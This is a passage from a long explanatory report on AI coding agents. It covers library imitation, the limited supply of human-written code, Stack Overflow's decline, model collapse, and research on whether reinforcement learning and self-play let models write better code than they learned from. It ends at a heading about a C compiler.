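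On 11 of the 15 tasks, agents reproduced the main ideas of the human-written library. For the Rust task, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both imitated clap, the usual Rust library for command options, copying the longer of its two styles of use. This is some of the best evidence that 2026 models still return to popular designs, even when nobody asks for them and the original isn't available. Imitation isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because established designs may be good.

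Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs written by agents that failed some tests and were longer than the expert's version. They attributed 64% of the excess code to libraries that were rigid or awkward to use, and only 14% to missing features. The agents were partly at fault too. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to search a library for function names it already expected, so it overlooked functions with other names. An unfamiliar design can therefore do badly even if it is better, which helps popular designs in the same way as the loop described earlier.

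Astra imitated human-written libraries less when given better instructions. The researchers told it that only coding agents would use its library, and had it write sample programs first and test the design with other agents. The share of function and type names that also appear in the human-written library fell from 19.4% to 13.4%, and the score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, about the same as the score for the human-written libraries. Designing a library this way cost $8.24 instead of $4.51.

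These tasks cover well-known kinds of library, so the designer could have learned good answers in training. They also test libraries rather than whole frameworks, where a poor early decision affects nearly every file. The results therefore show that agents can write many of the libraries they need, but not that they can invent a better way of organising applications.

### Limits set by the platform

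Every framework runs on a platform that the application's developer doesn't control. The small browser without outside packages still used the drawing functions of Windows, macOS and Linux. An agent could write its own text drawing, but the program would still depend on the operating system for memory, files and a place on the screen. Code on a web page has even less freedom, whether it uses React or something better, because the visitor's browser prevents it from reading files on the computer without permission.

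Some limits come from rules rather than technology. Apple reviews apps before allowing them in its App Store, and it has long required iPhone browsers to use its own engine, with exceptions for some markets such as the European Union. Even if FastRender's engine became excellent, Cursor couldn't offer it to most iPhone users unless Apple changed the rule.

These limits restrict what an application can do, and training a better model won't loosen them. But they apply equally to human programmers, so they don't cap how skilled models can become. They also permit nearly everything people currently use software for. The club's booking system, for instance, needs stored data, web pages and email, which ordinary platforms all allow.

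Outside services limit applications in a similar way. An agent might write the software for a new payment service in a few days, but the club couldn't take card payments with it until a bank agreed to process them.

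## The supply of human-written code

Language models learn to program largely from code that people wrote, whichever framework they use, and the supply of that code is limited. If AI developers have already trained on most of it, larger training runs may have too little new code.

### How much code there is

The best public count comes from The Stack v2, the successor to the collection of training code mentioned earlier. Most of its code is from Software Heritage, an archive of public repositories (the folders where projects keep their files and past versions). The Stack v2 has more than three billion files in over 600 languages, according to *Cracks in The Stack* (2025). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives its size as 67.5 terabytes. Cleaning and filtering left a training set of about 3 terabytes, or just over 900 billion tokens, even with some other material added.

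Files that survive such cleaning still repeat one another. Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026), in *SWHForest*, examined 52.1 million files from an educational subset of The Stack v2. They compared functions and classes by structure, ignoring names and fixed values, so these two count as the same:

```python
def get_x(self): return self.x
def get_y(o): return o.y
```

Excluding very small definitions, 33.8% of definitions in Java have a structure that occurs more than 100 times, compared with 24.9% in PHP and 4.4% in C. Most of the repeats are routine code that reads a stored value or sets up an object. Filters that look for identical text miss many of them because names or values differ, as they did in 73% of the repeated definitions in a sample of Python and JavaScript. A model probably learns little from the hundredth version, so the useful supply is smaller than the total number of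 tokens. The repeated definitions tend to be short, though, so they make up a smaller share of tokens than of definitions.

Private code is much harder to count because companies don't publish it. If ten million programmers each wrote 10,000 lines a year for ten years, at ten tokens a line, they would produce ten trillion tokens. That is eleven times the cleaned Stack v2, but every number in the calculation is a guess. Companies can license private material to AI developers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has done this with its archive. There seems to be no public total for private code licensed this way.

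| Quantity | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2 after cleaning | 900 billion tokens | Count |
| Largest known training sets in 2024, text and code | 15 trillion tokens | Developers' reports |
| Text on the indexed web | 500 trillion tokens | Estimate |
| The same with private text | up to 3,000 trillion tokens | Rough estimate |
| Private code | perhaps 10 trillion tokens | Guess |

The leading developers don't say how much of their training text is code, but they have probably used most of the good public code already. Anyone can download The Stack v2, a large dataset of public code, and it would fill only 6% of a 15-trillion-token training set.

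### When new text runs out

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web has about 30 times as much text as the largest known training sets. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer with 30 times the data should also use 30 times the parameters, which takes 900 times the computing power. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, training would use all of that text in about five years.

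The largest run that this text could support would take about 8×10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of the 2×10²⁹ that Epoch AI projected for 2030. When Epoch AI included images and video, it raised its estimate to between 6×10²⁸ and 2×10³² FLOP. But a model probably learns little about programming from video.

Code alone runs out much sooner. The Chinchilla study recommends around 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 45 billion parameters would use up all of The Stack v2 in one pass. The largest Llama 3.1 model has nine times as many parameters.

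### Reading the same code again

A developer who runs out of new code can train on the old code again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much this helps. They fitted the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of times the model repeats them after the first pass. D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. The constant R* came out at 15.39. For a trillion different tokens, the formula gives:

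| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1.00 trillion | 1.00 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.73 trillion | 0.85 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion | 0.39 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion | 0.08 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16.4 trillion | 0 |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on fresh text. A model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. By the fortieth pass, the developer trains on a trillion tokens but gets the benefit of 80 billion.

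The last row gives an upper limit, but only for this data and method. For the 900 billion tokens of The Stack v2, that limit would be equivalent to about 14.7 trillion fresh tokens.

The constant is reported to more decimal places than the evidence supports. The formula accounts for 78% of the variation in the 182 runs used to fit it, and Muennighoff and colleagues excluded some runs in which too much repetition had made the model worse. The models had at most about nine billion parameters and were trained on general web text, not code.

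Diffusion models, which fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing it from left to right, may also get more out of the same data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses this formula to compare them with ordinary language models, and finds that diffusion models do better when data are scarce.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on code, found across 117 training runs that code needs substantially more tokens per parameter than ordinary language does. A shortage would therefore affect coding sooner than the Chinchilla rule implies. Mixing in ordinary text helped when computing power was limited but did harm when more was available, so adding other text doesn't solve the shortage.

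Luo and colleagues' largest model had 3.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as theirs, examines several programming languages and notes that the earlier work studied only one.

### Why complete applications are scarcer

Public code is richest in small, common functions. Pennino and colleagues compared the Python files in their sample with the reference answers to 496 short exercises from MBPP, an older coding benchmark. For 227 of the exercises, the sample contained a function with the same structure as the answer. They checked 50 of these matches by hand and found that in 39 the function did the same task as the answer.

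A match for a whole booking application would probably be harder to find. Training collections also tend to split applications up. The sample contains about three files for each combination of project and language. The full subset has more files per project, since the sample covers only 40% of the eligible files, but probably still too few to show how a typical application fits together.

Even a complete repository leaves out much of the work. Say the tennis club's program contains this rule:

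```python
if member.age < 18 and start.hour >= 18:
    reject(booking)
```

A model can learn from these lines how to write such a rule, but not that the club's committee asked for it after adult members complained. The lines also don't show that the developer first tried hiding evening courts from juniors, which failed because some used a parent's account. She may also have spent an afternoon finding out why the rule stopped working when the clocks changed. An agent that builds an application must do this kind of work too, but the repository contains mostly the results.

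Some projects keep a partial record of the reasons behind their code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that The Stack v2 also includes issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and notebooks. An issue may explain why someone wanted a change, and reviewers of a pull request sometimes say why they rejected a design. Decisions made over the telephone don't appear in these records.

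Coding agents now record much more of this work. A session log contains the developer's request, the agent's commands, the error messages and the corrections. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,300 sessions, but most such logs remain private. If users let AI companies train on their logs, the companies could have better records of how people build software than any public repository provides.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

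Stack Overflow has been one of the largest public records of debugging. Programmers post an error and what they have tried, and others suggest corrections. It has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, but very few people now add to it. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German article, gives these monthly counts from the site's own database:

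| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had longer to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper. Counts for a single month also change between queries. PPC Land found 1,442 questions for July 2026, and KIberblick later found 1,175.

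The number had almost halved before ChatGPT existed, so AI isn't the only cause. Many programmers blame the site's harsh treatment of beginners. But the number fell much faster as AI tools spread. The share of surveyed developers who use these tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

At first, the site mainly lost questions that other people had already answered. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, which found that in the months after ChatGPT's launch, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while posts that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. The rise can't have lasted, because by September 2026 the site received fewer than 1,672 questions a month in total.

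Stack Overflow's head of community replied in October that critics confuse a change in how people find knowledge with the loss of the knowledge itself, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). This is a fair answer for older tools, since the archive still exists and models have learned from it, but it doesn't apply to a framework released this year. According to KIberblick, public questions and answers about new frameworks hardly appear any more, and it is an open question whether models can learn enough from documentation and code instead.

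Part of the discussion has moved to other public places. A developer interviewed in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* now looks for answers about a library in its GitHub issues, where he can read what its developers say. The rest takes place in private conversations with models. Agents can also find many answers by running the code, as in the earlier tests with changed libraries.

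### How much new code models write

Models also write a growing share of the public code that later models may learn from. Several groups estimate that share by counting contributions with a visible sign of AI, such as a line that names an agent as co-author. The table compares figures from *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026), *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) and Amplifying's *Agent Trends*:

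| Source | What it counts | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* | Commits to 5,682 projects behind widely used packages | 0.48% (August 2025) | 5.32% (July 2026) |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits to a set of scanned projects | 1.6% (December 2025) | 6.7% (March 2026) |
| AI World | Pull requests to a million important projects | 2% (October 2025) | 10% (May 2026) |
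| Amplifying | A sample of public pull requests on GitHub | – | 32.5% (September 2026) |

All of these figures miss undeclared AI use, so the true shares are probably higher. The figures differ partly because they cover different projects. People who maintain widely used packages may be more cautious about accepting AI contributions than people with hobby projects. None of the figures measures the share of code by volume, because each commit counts once whether it changes one line or ten thousand.

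Private code may contain more AI-written work. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* reports that AI wrote 26.9% of production code in early 2026, but it takes that figure from another outlet, ShiftMag.

Language models have written a much smaller share of all existing code than of new code. If public code grew by 10% in a year and models wrote a third of the addition, their code from that year would make up 3% of the total at year's end.

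### Model collapse

Training on AI-written code could make later models worse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models deteriorated when each generation learned from text generated by the one before, which they called model collapse. A simplified version with applications works like this:

1. People write 1,000 applications, three of which use an unusual but good design.
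2. A model learns from them and generates 1,000 new ones. Even if it reproduces each design with exactly the right probability, there is a 5% chance that none of the new applications uses the unusual one.
3. The next model learns only from the generated applications. If the design is missing from them, this model can't learn it from its training data.
4. Later generations lose other designs in the same way, and they also copy their predecessors' mistakes.

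If this went on long enough, a single design would take over, and the chance that it would be the unusual one is only 0.3%.

The third step requires generated data to replace human data. If a developer keeps the original 1,000 applications, every new model can still learn the rare design from them. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in training, the models deteriorated only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that, in a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow with every generation. In the same model, if developers add the generated data to everything they already have, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value.

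Developers can also filter generated code with tests before training on it. This removes many broken programs, so fewer mistakes pass to the next generation of models. It doesn't preserve variety, because programs that use the most common design pass the tests too. In 2024, Epoch AI saw promising signs but was unsure whether such checks would prevent model collapse. It also warned that imperfect checks could limit how much the data improve.

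Public code doesn't currently meet the condition for collapse, because archives such as Software Heritage still hold the code people wrote before AI tools became common, and developers can keep training models on it. New frameworks are more vulnerable, since models may write most of the example code from the start, leaving little human-written code to archive. If models also prefer older tools, there may be little generated code for new frameworks either.

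### Making up the shortage

Epoch AI says generated data already help in coding, where a developer can have a model write many programs and keep those that pass the tests. It speculatively estimated that generating the text for a large training run would take about as much computing power as the training itself, doubling the total. When DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, it used about 100 times as much computing power to generate games as to train the system.

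The E2E-SWE results give an idea of how many tokens it would take to generate complete applications. Claude Opus 5 wrote 263,000 tokens per project and fully resolved 67.7% of the projects, which works out to about 390,000 tokens for each working project. At that rate, a million working projects would take about 390 billion tokens, less than half the size of the cleaned Stack v2. They would also come with a record of the agent's commands and failed attempts, which most human projects lack.

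A large developer can therefore afford to generate the code. But Opus 5 would need about 1.5 million different specifications, each with reliable tests, far more than existing benchmarks contain. If most of the specifications described similar booking systems, the generated code would be as repetitive as the Java code in The Stack v2.

If models can learn something new from tested programs they wrote themselves, a shortage of human-written code seems more likely to raise the cost of further improvement than to stop it. The shortage also slows improvement on new frameworks, because someone has to produce and check the first examples.

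## Whether a model can write better code than it learned from

Generated programs can make up for a shortage of human-written code only if a model learns something new from them. An argument from information theory seems to show that it can't, and that no model could write better code than the people it learned from.

### The information argument

Let I(X; W) stand for the amount of information, in bits, that X gives about W. Here W is whatever makes software good, X is the code people have written, and Y is a model trained on that code, together with everything the model writes. By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem,

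I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Processing can lose information about W but can't add any. Enlarging a blurred photograph of a page, for example, won't reveal a word that the photograph doesn't already determine. The case against improvement is then:

1. Everything a model knows about programming reaches it through human-written code.
2. Training, sampling and filtering only process that code, so they add no information about how to write good software.
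3. Writing better code than people do takes information that their code doesn't contain.
4. Therefore, a model can't write better code than it learned from.

The inequality is beyond dispute, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject 1 or 3, or show that what a model lacks is not "information" in the sense used in 2.

### What running a program adds

Premise 1 doesn't hold once a model runs its code. The result depends on the computer and its software as well as on the training data, so the model gets information about W from outside the training data, which the inequality doesn't cover. For example, if the tennis club's developer wants to know which of two database queries is faster on her server, no collection of code contains the answer, but an agent can time both in a few seconds.

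This second route provides at most one bit of information per pass-or-fail result, and only about what the program does. Running the booking application can show that it stored a junior's evening booking, but not that the club forbids such bookings.

A defender of the argument can also reply that many program runs add no new information. Python's rules are public, and a program that lists prime numbers prints the same list every time. Anyone who knew the rules and had enough time could work out the output in advance, so in the theorem's sense the output contains no information beyond the program itself. This is correct, but working out the output may take more time than is available in practice.

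### What computing power can extract

DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go without human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the measures of classical information theory, the trained system contains almost no information. Yet it plays better than any person, and its parameters take up megabytes.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this paradox to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could derive perfect play from the rules and would gain nothing from watching games. A real learner can't derive perfect play this way, so it learns something from the games.

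For a limited learner, the information in data has two parts. Time-bounded entropy is the part that stays unpredictable, and epiplexity is the structure the learner can extract and keep. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss, so a model that improves a lot over a long time has taken in a lot of structure.

To test the idea, Finzi and colleagues generated data with cellular automata. An automaton of this kind is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first:

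| Rule | Behaviour | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats in a simple way | Everything, almost at once |
| 30 | Looks random | Nothing |
| 54 | Mixes order and disorder | More and more, slowly |

The three generating programs are nearly identical, but only one produced data with much structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise generating data with computations that are hard to reverse. In chess, a model learned more structure when it had to work out the moves from the final position than when it had to work out the position from the moves. In coding, this would mean running many programs, which is easy, and training a model to reconstruct each program from its outputs.

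This answers premise 2. The theorem is true of an observer with unlimited computing power, but a model also lacks things it could in principle derive from its data with more computing power. The answer is limited because epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful, so a model could master rule 54 without getting better at building booking systems.

### Outvoting the people it learned from

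Premise 3 fails even for a model that only imitates, since a group's code can contain enough information to beat every member of the group. Suppose three programmers each write a certain function correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is right 78% of the time, although no programmer is right more than 70% of the time.

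Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, produced this effect in chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in online games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data gave each game as a line of text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. When the rating limit was 1000 or 1300, the model played at about 1500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the available game points.

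The models did this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each move as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, its average result at this temperature can't exceed the best player's. Near 0, the model always makes the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, which is to be expected if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and blunder in different positions.

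The effect disappeared in a model trained on players rated up to 1500, which played no better than 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its data. A vote among mediocre players can remove their individual mistakes, but it won't produce an idea that none of them had.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill denoising" and distinguish it from "skill selection" and "skill generalization". A model using skill selection could write database queries as database specialists do and web pages as designers do, and so build an application that neither group could build alone. Skill selection probably explains much of current models' advantage over individual programmers, few of whom know twenty languages. Abreu and colleagues also found, in experiments with simulated experts, that a model needs varied data to exceed its sources.

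### Mistakes that most programmers share

Voting makes things worse when most of the voters are wrong. The table assumes that there are only two ways to write something and that the programmers choose independently:

| Each programmer is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |

There are usually many ways to get a function wrong, so the correct version can be the most common one even when most programmers make a mistake. For example, if 40% of programmers write the function correctly and the rest split evenly among ten different mistakes, the correct version is still the most common. Voting fails when one mistake is more common than the correct version.

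Security flaws are often like this, because insecure code usually works. Here are two ways to look up a member's bookings:

```python
# Unsafe: the typed name becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Safe: the database treats the name only as a value
db.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both forms find the bookings of a member called Ann. The first lets an attacker read everyone's bookings by typing database code instead of a name. If 60% of the examples in a model's training data used the first form, the model would write it about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, and nearly always at a very low temperature.

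In 2021, researchers at New York University had GitHub Copilot complete programs in 89 situations where a serious flaw was likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. Copilot was then a very early product, but in 2025 Veracode, which sells security testing, reported that over 100 models had introduced a known type of flaw in 45% of its tests. It found little difference between larger and smaller models. Neither study had people do the same tasks, so the figures don't show whether models introduce flaws more often than the programmers they learned from. They do suggest that training models to imitate human code hasn't removed these flaws.

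Training can still correct shared mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a program that scans code for known flaws can provide the score, so the model no longer depends on what most people do. This works only for flaws that somebody has already recognised.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning lets a model try programs that nobody has written, so it seems a more likely source of new abilities than imitation. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether it adds new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

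Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning and gave them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they made n attempts, counted the c correct ones and calculated

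pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. If one attempt in 256 succeeds, pass@1 is 0.4% and pass@256 is 100%.

These are the results for a model with seven billion parameters on mathematics problems held back from training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
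|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on the first attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Coding showed the same pattern. On about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, the original model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 20, and the original had solved all but one of those.

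Yue and colleagues suggest that the algorithm can reinforce only what the model tries. There are so many possible texts that a model has to rely on its pretraining to write anything sensible, and attempts that stray far from it are nearly always nonsense. If so, the pretrained model sets an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Because that model learned from human code, this is the best experimental support for the claim that human code limits future models. However, Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods, and they recommend better exploration, as well as training that lets a model act repeatedly and see the results.

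They also found that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, does add abilities. The smaller model's pass@k rose at every k, so its size had not set its original ceiling. Distillation does not explain how the stronger model gained those abilities, though.

The following month, researchers at Nvidia reached a more optimistic conclusion with ProRL, which trains a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, then checked a later version of the ProRL model question by question. Four of ProRL's developers took part. With at least 1,024 attempts per question, and sometimes as many as 16,384, they found:

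| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
| Only the original model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Luck affects which questions a model solves at these limits. If a model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. But if the models were equally able, luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it is unlikely to explain 175 losses against 48 gains. Some of the gains also look real. On three puzzle tasks, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown. One of these tasks was BoxNet, where Cheng and colleagues' model had also improved without being trained on the task.

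More often, the original model matched the trained one when given enough attempts. On a graph-colouring task, ProRL raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

### What counting attempts can't show

A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through wrong reasoning, and this becomes more likely the more attempts it gets. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning sound. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning than before, for any number of attempts up to 1,024.

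Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by hand, and found that the original model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school mathematics questions it rarely got right. The objection is also much weaker for code, since a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by luck. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench, so the evidence on short coding problems is mixed.

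No number of attempts, k, marks the limit of what a model can do. A language model gives every possible program some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any program. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that they used realistic numbers of attempts. But the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one then depends on how many attempts someone is willing to run.

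For complete applications, the answer depends on that choice. If a model meets each of an application's 38 requirements half the time, independently, it would build the whole application about once in 2³⁸ (275 billion) attempts. If training raises its reliability on each requirement to 99%, it would succeed 68% of the time. On a strict reading of pass@k, training added no ability, because the model could already build the application given enough attempts. But the tennis club could realistically get a working application only from the trained model.

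So even if Yue and colleagues are right about short problems, their result doesn't limit how much reinforcement learning can improve a model at writing applications, which involves solving many short problems. This argument assumes that a model can combine skills it learned separately.

### Combining skills

The evidence is mixed, and results depend on the subject and the training. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two separate mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed one of them, but almost always failed when a problem needed both.

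Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got much better results with code. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Some training problems had a moving box, and others had gravity. The model never practised problems that combined two such features, but its success rate on them rose from almost zero to 60–70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can join two modules without inventing a new line of reasoning. If they are right, models may make similar gains on applications, which people also build from modules.

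The same model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

Sun and colleagues also report one of the clearest cases of a new ability. They invented a small programming language for sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, based on an old puzzle game. On one family of puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts at every problem. The researchers tried three ways of training it:

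1. Scoring only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because every attempt failed.
2. Partial credit for each test passed got it started, but it stopped improving after about 100 steps and still solved almost nothing.
3. Starting with partial credit and then scoring only complete solutions worked. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. Then it rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving all the test problems.

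The third run would have appeared to hit a ceiling if it had ended 400 steps after the switch. But on a harder family of puzzles, the same recipe never produced a complete solution. Practising a related family first helped only when the two families needed similar ideas, and equal difficulty alone was not enough.

A model may need to see some examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning can make it better at combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's performance on chains of three to five calculations only if the model had already trained on chains of two. Without those examples it made no progress, although it could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that another team found the opposite, so the requirement may not be general. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026)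 found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising only the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. This favours training on whole applications, even though long attempts take more computation.

Nearly all these experiments gave the model no tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested an agent that could search a small collection of texts. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts of up to five searches, these are the numbers of such questions that each version solved, out of 100:

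| Version | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Original model | 77 |
| Trained to imitate expert searches | 73 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do. But after training, the agent solved five questions it couldn't solve before and failed one it previously could, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. The comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation is stronger. With the same 200 training problems, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained agent didn't, and missed only one that the imitation-trained agent solved.

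The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the limits of the original models as "largely unbreached", but also cites a method said to overcome them. The puzzle results show that these limits aren't absolute. None of the studies trained a model to build complete applications, and the models they examined most closely were much smaller than the leading ones.

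### Practice without human tasks

Reinforcement learning also usually depends on people for its tasks. AlphaZero avoided this dependence by playing against itself, and two projects have tried something similar with code.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets the problems and solves them. It proposes a short program and an input, and the computer runs them. The system discards the proposal if the program crashes, does something unsafe or gives different results on different runs. The others become three kinds of exercise:

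- predict the output from the program and the input,
- find an input that produces a given output,
- write a program that matches a set of inputs and outputs.

The computer can check every answer, so nobody has to write a problem or a solution. The last two kinds also reverse a computation, as Finzi and colleagues recommend. The model still starts with ordinary pretraining on human text, so the "zero" refers only to the training after that.

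These exercises are very different from an application. A booking system depends on the time, the network and what other members have just booked, so it would often fail the check for consistent results. Running a program also shows only what it does, not whether anyone would want a program that does it.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains a coding agent on real projects, using only their source code and the software they depend on, without bug reports or tests from people. The agent learns by putting bugs into the code and repairing them, and the bugs get harder as it improves. Throughout training, it did better on SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor than agents trained on human-written tasks. The paper calls these results early, but they are evidence that a model can create more useful repair tasks for itself than the ones people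 have collected.

When the method breaks working code, the original shows what a correct repair should achieve. People therefore don't need to write the tasks, but their programs are still the standard. An agent that designs a new application has no original to compare it with. The paper expresses hope that agents will eventually create new software from scratch, but its tests cover only changes to existing projects.

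### Algorithms that people had not found

A program that beats every known human solution can't simply have been copied from one. In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev found such programs for sorting, one of the most studied problems in computing. It built them one machine instruction at a time, starting without human examples, and received a score for correctness and speed. Its program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The new routines sorted very short lists up to 70% faster. They also made sorting lists of more than 250,000 items about 1.7% faster, because a program that sorts a long list repeatedly sorts short pieces of it. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted the routines.

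Unlike AlphaDev, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles four-by-four grids with 7 × 7 = 49.

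DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution for about three quarters of them and found a better one for about a fifth. A scheduling rule it wrote saves Google about 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide.

By 2026, developers could get similar results with ordinary coding agents. Luu's faster ripgrep and the Claude Opus 5.5 libraries that scored slightly above established human-written ones are modest improvements, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't write better code than the human code it learned from.

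Each of these successes had a clear way to compare two versions. A computer can count multiplications, time a search or run a test suite thousands of times a day, so a system can keep whatever scores best even if most of its ideas are bad. AlphaEvolve could probably make the tennis club's booking page load faster, but the same method couldn't determine whether members should be able to book two courts at once, because no program can score that answer until someone at the club decides what they want.

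## Tests, specifications and reference programs written by people

The question of double bookings points to a second way in which models rely on people. Even a model that writes better code than it learned from needs some standard for judging whether an application is right. People usually supply it in one of three forms:

- A specification states what the program should do, for example that juniors may not book evening courts.
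- A test suite lists particular cases with their correct results. In one test, a 15-year-old asks for a court at 19:00 and the program has to refuse.
- A reference program is an existing program whose behaviour counts as correct, such as the club's old booking system.

Suppose a junior asks for a court from 17:30 to 18:30. The specification doesn't define when evening begins, and the only test is for 19:00. The old program accepts the booking because it checks only the start time. Running a reference program answers every question of this kind, but the result doesn't show whether the committee wanted it or the developer overlooked the case.

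In 2026, agents wrote or translated three very large programs for which people had already built unusually good standards.

### A C compiler tested against GCC

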